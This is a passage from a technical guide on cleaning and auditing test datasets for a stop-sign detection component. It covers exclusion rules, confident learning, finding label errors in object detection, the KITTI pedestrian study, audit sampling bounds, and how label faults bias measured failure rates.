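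Even for training data, more cleaning does not always produce a better model. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) reports that cautious removal of outliers improved a model that identifies crops from satellite data, while removing too many made it worse.

### Rules for a defensible exclusion

Reviewers should not see whether the component failed on an image. Suppose that 16 of the 60 remaining images are hard to judge, and that the component failed on six of these. If reviewers don't know the results and exclude half of the 16, they will remove three failures on average, giving a failure rate of about 0.15%. If they know the results, they can find a reason to exclude only the six failures, which gives 0.12%. This can happen without dishonesty, because anyone who knows that the component failed is likely to look harder for a fault in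 the image.

The component's failure on an image is weak evidence that the record is faulty. The crop study found that a fixed model was unusually unreliable on the flagged items, but notes that this result cannot distinguish wrong labels from cases that are merely hard. The team should therefore not use the component's errors or confidence to choose images for review.

The simplest way to keep reviewers blind to the component's results is to finish the review before anyone runs the component. If the results already exist, someone outside the development team can give reviewers the images without the results. DataEval describes test engineers as typically independent of the developers, which makes them suitable for this role. They can also mix in some unflagged images to see how often reviewers exclude ordinary ones.

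Like the other dataset requirements, the reasons for excluding a record have to be checkable and set before the component is first scored. For example, a rule might exclude images in which "at least 10% of the pixels are missing because of a copying error". This rule also applies to images that the component got right, so it removes 38 of those along with the two failures.

Clinical trials have a procedure for cases that the rules did not foresee. The FDA's guidance lets statisticians review the data and revise the analysis plan while they do not yet know which patients received which treatment. They must finish the plan before they find out, and formally record the dates on which they did each. In a test of a learned component, reviewers could likewise add reasons for excluding records until somebody sees the first score.

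Each exclusion needs a log entry with the file's identifier, the measure and value that triggered the flag, the reason, the reviewer and the date. DataEval's output already includes the measure and its value. The team should keep the excluded files so that an assessor can look at them. Jöckel and colleagues propose storing the version of the data along with such checks, which would be written as notebooks (documents that combine explanations with runnable code). An assessor could then rerun the isolation forest and see whether it flags the same 100 images.

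Finally, the test report should give both figures, 0.20% before the exclusions and 0.18% after, and the number of images and failures removed for each reason. If the component passes only after the exclusions, the safety board will then know that its decision depends on those 40 images and can inspect them one by one.

Faults may remain among the 9,900 images that the detector did not flag, and reviewers can estimate how many by checking a random sample. If a sample of 300 contains no corrupt images, reviewers can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged images, or about 99, are corrupt. Gröger and colleagues want a person to confirm every problem in evaluation data, but they concede that some bias remains because the program chooses which images people look at.

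### When a corrupt record should stay

Whether a corrupt image belongs in the test depends on where the damage happened. If a disk error damaged the file after the drive, the car's component would have received a good image, so the damaged one does not represent the conditions of use. But if the car's own camera sometimes delivers frames with a missing strip, or mud covers part of the lens, the component will have to deal with such images on the road, so they belong in the test.

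According to the documentation of Deepchecks, a toolkit for testing models and data, a model "can be excused for failing on a totally dark image". DataEval's guidance treats a wrong answer on a test image unlike anything in the training data as a reason to collect more training data, not as evidence that the model failed. These views help engineers understand why a component went wrong, but they do not justify leaving the failure out of a safety argument, because a car relying on that component would still act on the wrong answer.

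The test dataset may contain too many of these images. In the example, 40 of 10,000 images are corrupt, or one in 250. If the damage came from the camera, and records from the cars show that it affects only one frame in 2,000, the team should keep the images and reweight them. The component failed on 2 of the 40 corrupt images (5%) and on 18 of the 9,960 others (0.181%), so its failure rate in use is

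0.9995 × 0.181% + 0.0005 × 5% ≈ 0.183%.

With only 40 images, the true failure rate on corrupt frames could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence, which would raise the result to about 0.19%. A team that expects corrupt frames in use may want to collect more.

A car may also have a program that rejects damaged frames before they reach the component. The test images should then pass through the same program, with the same settings, so that the test leaves out only what the car would reject. The safety argument still has to cover what the car does without the frame. Kläs and colleagues similarly count a missed sign as a safety violation only if the component gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. Under their definition, a black frame that triggers such a warning is not a violation, but the car still needs a safe response, such as slowing down until the camera works again.

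## Finding and correcting wrong labels

A sharp, well-lit photograph of a stop sign may be labelled "no stop sign". Outlier checks won't flag it, because the picture itself is not unusual. Somebody has to compare the picture with its label to find the fault, and doing this for 100,000 pictures is slow, so teams usually have a model pick out the labels that look wrong, and people check only those.

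### Confident learning

Confident learning is the best-known method for finding wrong class labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (*Confident Learning*, 2019) built it from several older ideas, and the Cleanlab toolkit includes it. The method needs each item's given label and a model's predicted probability of each class for that item.

The probabilities have to come from a model that did not train on the item, because a model can memorise a wrong label and then predict it. The team splits the data into, say, four parts, trains on three of them, predicts the fourth, and repeats this until every item has a prediction. Northcutt and colleagues, in their survey of ten test sets, got the best results from a model trained first on the training data and then on parts of the test set in this way. Such a model can help check the test labels, but it must never be used as the component itself, because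 it has trained on test items.

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for ten images:

| Image | Given label | Probability of a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stop sign | 0.95 |
| B | Stop sign | 0.90 |
| C | Stop sign | 0.85 |
| D | Stop sign | 0.80 |
| E | Stop sign | 0.10 |
| F | No stop sign | 0.05 |
| G | No stop sign | 0.10 |
| H | No stop sign | 0.15 |
| I | No stop sign | 0.40 |
| J | No stop sign | 0.80 |

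The threshold for each class is the average probability of that class among the images with that label. The threshold for "stop sign" is 0.72, the average of the first five numbers. The threshold for "no stop sign" is 0.70, the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20.

An image probably shows a stop sign if its probability of a stop sign is at least 0.72, and probably shows none if its probability of no sign is at least 0.70. (With more classes, an image may pass several thresholds, and the highest probability then decides.) The program counts the images in a table of given against likely labels:

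| Given label | Probably a stop sign | Probably no stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4 | 1 |
| No stop sign | 1 | 3 |

Image I passes neither threshold, so the program leaves it out of the count. The program then scales each row to add up to its five labels, which turns the second row into 1.25 and 3.75. It estimates that 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 of the ten labels are wrong.

Finally, it ranks the images by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Image E scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, image J scores −0.60 and image I scores +0.20, so reviewers start with E, then look at J.

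Separate thresholds matter when the model is less sure of one class. If stop signs are rare in the data, the average probability might be only 0.45 for "stop sign" but 0.95 for "no stop sign". A program that picks the more likely class would not flag an image labelled "no stop sign" with a stop-sign probability of 0.48. Confident learning flags it because 0.48 is above the average for "stop sign" and 0.52 is far below the average for "no stop sign".

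*Confident Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, its method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The model's probabilities may be somewhat off, but the chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class. The method allows for leopards being labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but the proof does not cover cases where blurred photos of leopards are mislabelled more often than sharp ones.

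This fits stop signs poorly because annotators overlook half-hidden signs far more often than clear ones. If they overlook most of the half-hidden signs, the model will learn that such images contain no sign. Its predictions will then agree with the wrong labels, so the program will flag few of them.

Only about half of the flagged labels in the survey were actually wrong. Some of the others were correct labels for unusual pictures, such as "aeroplane" for a runway seen from the cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise reports that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, did not match those that people recognised.

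### Calibration and rare classes

A simpler program skips the thresholds and ranks items only by the model's confidence in the given label. This works badly for rare classes, because models tend to be underconfident about them. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, November 2025) reported that calibrating the model first largely solves this problem. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the images with a stop-sign probability of 0.8 show a stop sign.

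One example is a set of text messages, 90% of them legitimate. Before calibration, the five most suspicious messages were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages mislabelled "legitimate", the kind of error a spam filter's developer would most want to find.

Across 19 text and tabular datasets, calibration significantly improved all four detection methods tested. A few dozen calibration items were enough to produce some benefit, and using more than a few hundred added little. When the calibration items had wrong labels, most of the benefit disappeared, but the results were not significantly worse than without calibration.

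Chibane and colleagues measured success indirectly, by discarding the suspect examples, training a classifier on the remaining data and scoring it on clean test data. They didn't study photographs or try to correct a test dataset. But calibration takes little effort, and a team whose images mostly show no stop sign has good reason to try it, because without it reviewers may spend their time on stop signs with correct labels.

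### Why boxes are harder than class labels

Annotators for object detection draw a box around each object and name its class. They can draw the box badly, choose the wrong class, draw a box where no object is visible, or miss an object.

Reviewers can find the first three faults by checking the existing boxes one at a time. An overlooked pedestrian has no box, so reviewers have to search the entire image. Confident learning also has difficulty with overlooked pedestrians, because it needs a given label to compare with the prediction.

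Programs look for overlooked objects by running an object detector, a model that draws its own boxes. A predicted box that matches no label may mark an overlooked object, or it may be the model's mistake. To decide whether two boxes match, programs divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A common minimum for a match is 0.5.

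### Ranking the suspect boxes

Suspected label errors can be ranked by loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, which is large where a confident prediction contradicts a label. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) used two-stage object detectors, which first propose regions and then classify the objects and adjust their boxes. They added up the losses from both stages and inspected the 200 highest-ranked suspects in each of several datasets.

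In KITTI, a driving dataset, Schubert and colleagues found 96 real label faults this way, but none was a missing box. Most (75) were boxes with no visible object, often because a bus had driven in front of something that was visible a few frames earlier. In COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday scenes, the top suspects included just one missing box, although missing boxes were the most common fault there. Objects that the model had failed to detect produced such high losses that they filled the list. When Schubert and colleagues looked only at predicted boxes that hardly overlapped any label, the top 200 suspects led them to 125 missing boxes in COCO and 175 in VOC. A team using this method should run a separate search for missing boxes.

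Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020), in *MetaDetect*, train a second model to predict whether each box from an object detector is correct, using features such as the box's size, the detector's confidence and the number of overlapping candidate boxes. They designed it to catch the detector's mistakes, but it can also be used to find label faults. If a box matches no label but the second model rates it as correct, a label may be missing. However, the second model is trained on the same labels. If annotators often overlooked small pedestrians, it will learn to rate small boxes as less likely to be correct.

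*ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) scores each image separately for overlooked, badly located and misnamed objects, then combines the scores with a geometric mean. Low scores suggest label errors. For overlooked objects, the method considers only predictions with a confidence above 0.95. In one COCO image, annotators had missed a fire hydrant that the model detected with a confidence of 0.998. The high threshold reduces false alarms, but a model will rarely be that confident about a half-hidden stop sign, so the method can miss such an object if annotators overlooked it.

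In driving data, a program can also find missing labels by comparing successive frames. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) looked for objects that a model detected consistently from frame to frame, with a plausible size and speed, but that had no label in any frame. Commercial vendors had labelled the data they used, but the researchers still found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from the Lyft driving dataset. They also checked a 15-second scene of their own exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. The ten top suspects for each kind of object included 18 of these (75%), but this rate comes from a single scene and may not hold elsewhere. One of the unlabelled objects in their own data was a motorcycle close to the car, which was visible for less than a second and which their organisation's auditors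 had also missed.

### Learning from simulated faults

*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, August 2025) describes a way to train a model to find label faults using deliberately altered labels. The method randomly deletes some existing labels, changes the class of others and adds some for objects that aren't there. The model learns to find these faults from the photograph, the altered labels and another model's predictions. The method works for boxes and for segmentation, where annotators outline the exact shape of each object.

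On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it found 96% of the simulated faults, and 40% of its flags were correct. It found only 70% of the known real faults (323 of 459). Fewer than 7% of its flags matched a known real fault, so reviewers would have had to check about 15 flags for each one found.

Even 70% probably overstates the method's detection rate on real faults. The researchers compiled the list of 459 real faults by checking suspects from this method and one other, so it omits faults that both methods missed. Some apparent false alarms may likewise be real faults that nobody has confirmed. Random deletion is as likely to remove a clearly visible object as an ambiguous one, whereas people mostly overlook objects that are hard to see. A safety argument should therefore not treat a detection rate on simulated faults as the rate for real ones.

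### The KITTI pedestrian study

A fair test of these methods needs a dataset in which people have already found nearly all the real faults. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* describes one that Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) created from 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. They considered only pedestrians to keep the experiment manageable.

Annotators first searched every image for people, using two procedures with three annotators each. In one, they drew boxes directly. In the other, they marked each person with a point and then drew boxes around the points. The researchers merged the results and removed duplicates by hand.

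For each box, 11 annotators then answered whether it contained a real human, and 11 said what the person was doing, because KITTI has separate classes for cyclists and people sitting down. Boxes with a lot of disagreement got 11 more answers to each question. The probability that a box contained a pedestrian was the share who saw a human multiplied by the share who saw someone standing or walking. Experts checked 200 of the images and found that the new labels missed about 0.5% of the pedestrians.

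Penquitt and colleagues compared the original labels with the new ones. They called a pedestrian overlooked if no original box touched the new one, and called the original box misfitting if the two overlapped with an IoU below 0.5. The number of faults depended heavily on the minimum pedestrian size and on how sure the annotators had to be.

| Pedestrians counted | Overlooked, probability at least 0.5 | Misfitting, at least 0.5 | Overlooked, at least 0.8 | Misfitting, at least 0.8 |
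|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 683 | 179 | 272 | 115 |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 341 | 173 | 121 | 112 |
| Also at least 25 pixels tall | 228 | 156 | 97 | 109 |
| Also at least 40 pixels tall | 91 | 114 | 42 | 87 |

The figure of at least 18% missing or inaccurate labels comes from the third row. Counting only pedestrians with a probability of at least 0.8 gives 97 + 109 = 206 faults, which the researchers divide by 206 + 896. Counting every pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.5 gives 862 faults, or 49%. By the same formula, a minimum height of 40 pixels would give about 13%, so 18% is not a lower limit for every purpose.

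The number of overlooked pedestrians changes much more than the number of misfitting boxes, because many of the overlooked people are small or hard to see. A developer has to choose the row that fits the vehicle. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels tall may not matter to a slow shuttle bus but could matter to a car on a country road.

Penquitt and colleagues then tried to find the faults by combining two object detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, with three methods: the loss method, MetaDetect and ObjectLab. Including the "don't care" regions raised the number of clear faults at least 25 pixels tall to 330. The boxes drawn by YOLOX covered at most 186 of these, so the other 44% could not be found with it. Cascade R-CNN's boxes covered up to 260. With smaller and less certain pedestrians included, up to 66% of the faults went undetected.

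Better ranking would not find these faults, because a program cannot rank a box that the detector never proposed. Both detectors rarely proposed small boxes because their training labels included few small pedestrians. Annotators had left small pedestrians out of the labels for both the training and test data, which made the omissions in the test data hard to find.

No ranking method was always best. MetaDetect did better than YOLOX's confidence scores but worse than Cascade R-CNN's. ObjectLab did much worse than the others, probably because the researchers had removed its 0.95 threshold. But with the threshold, it would have found very few faults.

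### When cheap relabelling adds errors

The KITTI study also compared ways of checking the boxes. The quickest was to ask 11 annotators a single question, "Is the object a pedestrian?", which took about 38 seconds of working time per box. It introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

Part of the reason is that the majority in a small group of annotators can differ by chance from the majority of all annotators. Suppose that 65% of all annotators would call a distant figure a pedestrian. If 11 of them vote, there is a 15% chance that the majority will say no. With 33 votes, the chance falls to 4%. Splitting the question into "Is it a real human?" and "What is the activity?" also helped, since annotators no longer had to decide for themselves what counts as a pedestrian.

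A team can test its correction procedure before using it on suspected label errors. It gives the annotators images whose labels experts have already settled and counts how many correct labels the annotators change.

### What remains after correction

Suppose that 300 of 10,000 test items have wrong labels, and a detection method finds 60% of them. Reviewers correct those 180 labels without mistakes, which leaves 120 wrong and lowers the label-fault rate from 3% to 1.2%. That is six times the failure-rate target of 0.2% in the stop-sign example. To meet the requirement of at most one wrong label in 1,000, the method would have to find 290 of the 300, or about 97%.

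If half of the flags are false alarms, reviewers look at 360 items to find the 180 faults. If they also change 5% of the 180 correct labels by mistake, they add nine faults, and 129 remain.

A second method that also finds 60% would reduce the 120 to 48 if its misses were independent of the first method's. Independence is unlikely if both methods rely on object detectors trained on the same labels.

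In a real project, nobody would know how many faults remain, so the team would still have to recheck a random sample of the items.

### Correcting the labels

Correction starts with the written rules for annotators, because people can't agree on a label if the rules are unclear. In the KITTI study, some annotators drew a box around the visible part of a half-hidden person, while others estimated where the whole body was. Both methods are reasonable, but if a dataset mixes them, a component that follows either one will score lower on the images labelled the other way.

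Several people should then label each suspect item independently. In the survey of ten test sets, Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect to five workers, who could choose the original label, the label suggested by the program, both or neither. The original label stood if at least three chose it. In ImageNet, 2,916 of the 5,440 suspects fell short of that threshold. A majority agreed on the suggested label for 1,428 of these, about half. The rest had no simple correction, because a majority chose "both" (597) or "neither" (293), or there was no majority (598).

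Hiding the program's suggestion from reviewers at first is safer. When experts reviewed some of the same suspect ImageNet images, they accepted the suggested label for 18%, compared with 25% for the ordinary workers, and chose "neither" more often. Northcutt and colleagues think the experts may have known a better label than the two offered, which is a reason to let reviewers enter their own.

If reviewers disagree, a more experienced person should decide, with access to the neighbouring frames and the annotators' reasons. This step, called adjudication, takes time, so it makes sense only for disputed items. In a similar process, at least two ImageNet experts reviewed each image, and they discussed the 23% on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus.

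Some items, such as the patch of red behind a branch, will still have no clear answer. They need a separate "ambiguous" class, because a yes or no would look more certain than it is. The team can also store the share of annotators who chose each answer, as in the KITTI study.

The rule for scoring ambiguous items can decide whether a component passes. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 stop-sign images are ambiguous, and the component reports no sign in 30 of them. It also misses 130 of the clear signs. It passes with 130 misses if the team excludes the ambiguous images, but fails with 160 if the team counts the 30 as misses. The team should set the rule before the first test and report both figures. For a safety argument, counting the 30 as misses is the cautious choice.

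Finally, the team should save the corrected labels in a new version of the dataset and keep the old version unchanged. For each change, a log should record the old and new labels, the annotators' answers, the person who decided and the method that flagged the item. The team then has to rescore every component it wants to compare, because results on different versions are not comparable.

### Using the component under test to find suspects

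The team already has the tested component's outputs, so reviewers can easily find suspect labels by checking every image where the component and the label disagree. However, they will then correct mainly the labels that count against the component, so its score will rise whether or not the increase is justified.

An example shows that the objection is right. A test dataset has 10,000 images, some with stop signs and some without, and 300 of the labels are wrong. The component gives the wrong answer on 200 images, so its true error rate is 2%. On 60 of those 200, the label is also wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the component's answer matches the label on these 60 images, and the test counts it as correct.

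| | Before correction | After reviewing all disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on images with correct labels | 140 | 140 |
| Right answers scored as errors because the label is wrong | 240 | 0 |
| Wrong answers scored as correct because the label is wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Measured error rate | 3.8% | 1.4% |

Every correction was justified and the labels are much better, but the measured error rate has gone from too high to too low, because each of the 60 remaining wrong labels causes a failure of the component to be counted as a correct output. Correcting all 300 wrong labels would give the true rate of 2%.

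The same bias can affect comparisons between models. In the ImageNet part of the survey, the program used ResNet-50's predictions to choose suspect images and suggest new labels. An image counted as correctable only if most reviewers preferred the suggested label. On the correctable images, ResNet-50 rose from 20th place under the original labels to second under the corrected ones, as one would expect from the way the images were chosen. Some of the apparent advantage of smaller models on those images may have the same cause, especially since ResNet-18, which ranked first, has a similar design. Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check ImageNet images that the program had not flagged, and about 16% of those had faulty labels.

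Using a different model to find suspected label faults reduces the bias. This model should have a different design and, if possible, different training data. A change of design alone may not help much, because a model trained on labels with the same omissions will probably miss the same signs as the component.

Reviewers should also check some images on which the component and the label agree, without knowing which images these are. In the example, the label is faulty in 60 of the 9,620 agreements. A random selection of 380, as many as there were disagreements, would contain two or three of these faults on average. That is far too few to correct the dataset, but if reviewers find even one, the team knows that 1.4% is too low. The team can then estimate how many faults remain and allow for them.

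As with exclusions, the team should finish its corrections before anyone runs the component. If somebody finds a wrong label later, the team should apply the same search to the whole dataset instead of fixing only that item.

The most reliable remedy is to recheck every item. In the KITTI study, drawing and checking the boxes by the most careful procedure took about 230 seconds of annotators' time per box, plus some manual work to remove duplicates. At that rate, 10,000 boxes would take about 635 hours. The annotators, who worked for a provider in Ukraine, earned €4.50 an hour, so the wages would come to less than €3,000. Annotators elsewhere may cost several times as much. Training datasets are often too large to recheck in full, but the expense is modest for a test dataset used to decide whether a car may drive on public roads.

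## Estimating the remaining label faults and their effect on the failure rate

A team that has corrected every suspect label still doesn't know how many wrong labels remain. It needs the label-fault rate, the share of items in the conditions of use whose reference label is wrong or missing, because any such fault could hide a missed stop sign.

### Why the number of suspects is not the label-fault rate

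ImageNet's estimated rate of faulty labels more than triples when unflagged images are included. In the survey by Northcutt and colleagues, workers confirmed label faults in 2,916 of the 5,440 images the program had flagged, or about 6% of all 50,000 images. Experts found faulty labels on 16% of unflagged images. Since 89% of the collection was unflagged, this adds about 14 percentage points, for a total of about 20%.

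The share of suspected label faults that turn out to be real varies between datasets. Workers confirmed 26% of the suspected faults in CIFAR-100 but 90% of those in AudioSet, a collection of sound recordings.

Annotators have since rechecked all the ImageNet images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) excludes the images those annotators were unsure about and reports 11.1%. An older relabelling gives 15.7%.

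| How the ImageNet figure came about | Labels counted as wrong |
|---|---|
| Suspects flagged by the program | 10.9% |
| Suspects confirmed by workers | 5.8% |
| Confirmed suspects plus the estimate for unflagged images | about 20% |
| Older relabelling | 15.7% |
| New relabelling, as used by Guo | 11.1% |

The estimates differ partly because of how a fault is defined. More than half of the faults the experts found among unflagged images were in pictures that showed the labelled object and another one. Counting those labels as correct would lower the experts' estimate to roughly 9%. This narrower definition of a fault is the right one for the stop-sign component, because "stop sign" is a correct label for a picture of a stop sign and a bus.

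Checking only the items a model got wrong doesn't give the dataset's rate of label faults either. Guo found wrong labels in 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and in 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which presents a corrected set of questions about long documents, describes the overall error rate as unmeasured because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for.

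### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample is a random sample of test items whose labels people recheck. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends random samples for estimating the label error rate, because programs that search for errors produce a biased selection. It also recommends sampling whole images instead of single boxes. Boxes in the same image depend on each other, and an overlooked object has no box to sample.

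If reviewers find k faults among n randomly chosen items, the exact upper bound η on the label-fault rate is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) · ηⁱ · (1 − η)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to i = k,

where α is the permitted probability of error. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and it is the same calculation as for missed signs. With no faults found, it reduces to (1 − η)ⁿ = α. For a bound of 0.001, this gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000 at 95% confidence, and about 9,200 at 99.99%. Every fault found raises the number of items needed.

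| Faults found | Items needed at 95% confidence | Items needed at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 11,800 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 13,900 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 19,600 |

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the bell curve. Klie and colleagues advise against it because it performs poorly for rates near zero. If reviewers check only ten images and find no faults, this interval has a margin of error of zero, which would imply that the whole dataset has no faults.

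They also prefer a formula for sampling without replacement, which matters for small datasets. With this formula, about 5,700 checks are enough to show with 99.99% confidence that at most 10 of 10,000 particular labels are wrong. A claim about use on the road depends instead on the rate at which the labelling process produces faults, for which the binomial figure of 9,200 checks applies.

A plan that allows no faults rejects most good datasets. If the true label-fault rate is 0.0005, half the limit, a sample of 9,200 has only a 1% chance of containing no faults. Even at 0.0001, the chance is 40%.

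Klie and colleagues propose acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which the team decides in advance how many faults it will tolerate in a sample. With a sample of 23,000 images and a limit of seven faults, a dataset with a fault rate of 0.001 passes at most once in 10,000 audits, while one with a rate of 0.0002 passes about 90% of the time. A two-stage version saves work by settling clear cases after a smaller first sample. Acceptance sampling doesn't estimate the fault rate, but here the developer only has to show that it is at most 0.001.

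The team has to set the sampling plan before the audit. If it keeps adding images to the sample until the bound looks good, the stated confidence level no longer holds. Correcting the faults found in the sample doesn't improve the labels outside it, so if the dataset fails the audit, the team has to search the whole dataset again and then draw a new sample.

### Agreement between reviewers

One way to decide whether an audited label is wrong is double annotation, in which two people label every image independently and disputed images go to adjudication. The ImageNet experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the ordinary workers. At the experts' speed, two reviewers who each label 9,200 images would need about 340 hours in total.

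Teams often report how well the reviewers agree. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they gave the same answer, but this can be high by chance when one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both reviewers answered at random with their usual frequencies. Suppose two reviewers look at 1,000 street images. Both see a stop sign in 20, each sees one alone in another 10, and neither sees one in the other 960. They agree on 98% of the images. Each reports a sign in 3%, so the expected agreement is 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2%, and kappa is only 0.66. (It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

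Neither measure shows whether the reviewers are right. Suppose each reviewer misses a stop sign in 1% of images. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 98% of images, and both miss the sign in only 0.01%, or 10 of 100,000. Now suppose half of each reviewer's mistakes are small signs that everybody overlooks. Both then miss the sign in about 0.5% of images, or 500 of 100,000, which is 50 times as many, yet their agreement rises to about 99%.

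Statistical methods can combine several people's labels and estimate how reliable each person is without knowing the right answers. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, traces these methods to work from 1979 on doctors who disagreed about patients. A later team used one for radar images of volcanoes on Venus, where nobody could check the ground, and compared each scientist with an estimate from the others' labels. Most of these methods assume that labellers make mistakes independently, and Su cites a comparison in which estimates based on this assumption became less reliable as the labellers became more dependent.

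More reviewers with the same view of the scene therefore won't help much with small signs. It is better to give reviewers information that the original annotators lacked, such as full-size photographs, later frames in which the car is closer, or a map of known signs.

Auditors' mistakes also limit what an audit can show. The two ImageNet relabellings agree on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images, according to Guo. If auditors notice only 80% of label faults, finding no faults in 9,200 images supports a bound of 0.00125 instead of 0.001, and the team needs about 11,500 images to restore the 0.001 bound. The team can plant known faults to see how many the auditors notice, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

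### From the label-fault rate to the allowed misses

Kläs and colleagues derive their allowance for wrong labels by splitting the component's real misses into those that the test counts and those that it doesn't:

P(miss) = P(miss and counted) + P(miss and not counted).

The part that the test counts can't be larger than the measured miss rate. A real miss goes uncounted only if the label is wrong, so the uncounted part can't be larger than the label-fault rate. Therefore

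true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + label-fault rate.

This holds however the label faults are distributed. The two sides are equal only in the worst case, when every wrong label hides a miss and every counted miss is real.

For this reason, a label-fault rate of 0.001 lowers the limit from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64. The table shows other rates for the same target of 0.002, 100,000 images and 99.99% confidence. It gives exact maximums, which are one higher than the published limits allow.

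| Label-fault rate | Left for the measured rate | Highest number of misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 149 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 106 |
| 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The 64 counted misses and 100 possible hidden ones add up to 164, which is more than 149 because the limit of 149 has to allow for luck in all the misses. The total of 164 treats the label-fault rate as a fixed allowance, so luck matters only for the misses counted in the test.

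That is correct only if the developer knows the label-fault rate. In practice, the developer estimates it from an audit, and the audit's bound may also be wrong. If the test and the audit each have an error probability of 0.0001, the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong can reach 0.0002. The developer therefore has to divide the permitted 0.0001 between the test and the audit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem when a language model decides which outputs of an AI agent are failures. In one of the paper's two methods, the developer splits both the tolerated failure probability and the permitted probability of error.

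An equal split makes little difference in the stop-sign example. With 0.00005 for each, the audit needs about 9,900 faultless images instead of 9,200, and the component may miss 63 signs instead of 64. A larger audit raises the number of allowed misses much more. If reviewers check 19,800 images without finding a fault, the label-fault bound falls to 0.0005, and the limit rises to about 104 misses.

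### Stop signs that nobody labelled

Every test image in the example is supposed to contain a stop sign. If the team picks its 100,000 images by searching for the label "stop sign", it leaves out any sign that the annotators overlooked.

The overlooked stop signs are among the images labelled "no stop sign", so the audit has to search those as well as the chosen images. The only wrong labels in the chosen images are on pictures that don't show a stop sign, and these can only make the component look worse.

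Suppose the annotators labelled a million street images, 100,000 as "stop sign" and 900,000 as "no stop sign". To keep the overlooked signs to 100, or about 0.001 of all the signs, at most one in 9,000 of the "no stop sign" images may contain a sign. Showing this at 95% confidence takes a random sample of about 27,000 of these images in which no signs are found, and at 99.99% confidence about 83,000. The sample is nine times as large as before because the same 100 faults are spread over nine times as many images.

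The team can reduce the work by searching more heavily where overlooked signs are likely, such as near junctions, and weighting the results to account for each image's chance of selection. Images elsewhere still need some chance of selection. Li and colleagues similarly require every true failure to have a positive probability of being audited, because a labeller could otherwise keep missing the same kind of failure without anybody noticing.

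Choosing test images by place avoids most of the problem. If the road authority has a list of junctions with stop signs, the team can take images from those junctions regardless of how the annotators labelled them. The test dataset then includes signs the annotators overlooked, and the ordinary audit can find them. This method still misses signs that are not on the authority's list, but there is no obvious reason why a clerk would forget the same signs that an annotator overlooks.

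### Independent and shared faults

Wrong labels can make a component look worse or better than it is. Take a test with two possible answers, a component with a true error rate e, and a label-fault rate η. If the component is equally likely to be wrong on well-labelled and mislabelled items, the test counts an error in two situations. Either the component is wrong and the label right, or the component is right and the label wrong. The measured error rate is

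e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η.

With a true error rate of e = 0.002 and a label fault rate of η = 0.001, the measured error rate is 0.001998 + 0.000998 ≈ 0.003. A component that makes 200 errors on 100,000 items therefore appears to make about 300, and a perfect component would appear to make 100. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of classes. If label faults depend only on the true class, and the right label is still the most common one for each class, a perfect classifier has a measured accuracy of 1 − η, and no other classifier has a higher one.

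Label faults matter most when the labels have a higher error rate than the component. Cormack and Kołcz's *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* describes this situation for email, where labels from users or outside reviewers had higher error rates than the best filters. If 1% of the labels for the component above were faulty, it would appear to make nearly 1,200 errors, and faulty labels would cause about five in six of them.

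Shared faults instead lower the measured failure rate. If the component gives the same wrong answer as every wrong label, each fault hides one error, and the measured rate is e − η. In the example this is 0.001, so the component appears to make 100 errors instead of 200.

Most real datasets will lie between these cases. If the component is wrong on a share s of the mislabelled items, the measured rate is e + η(1 − 2s).

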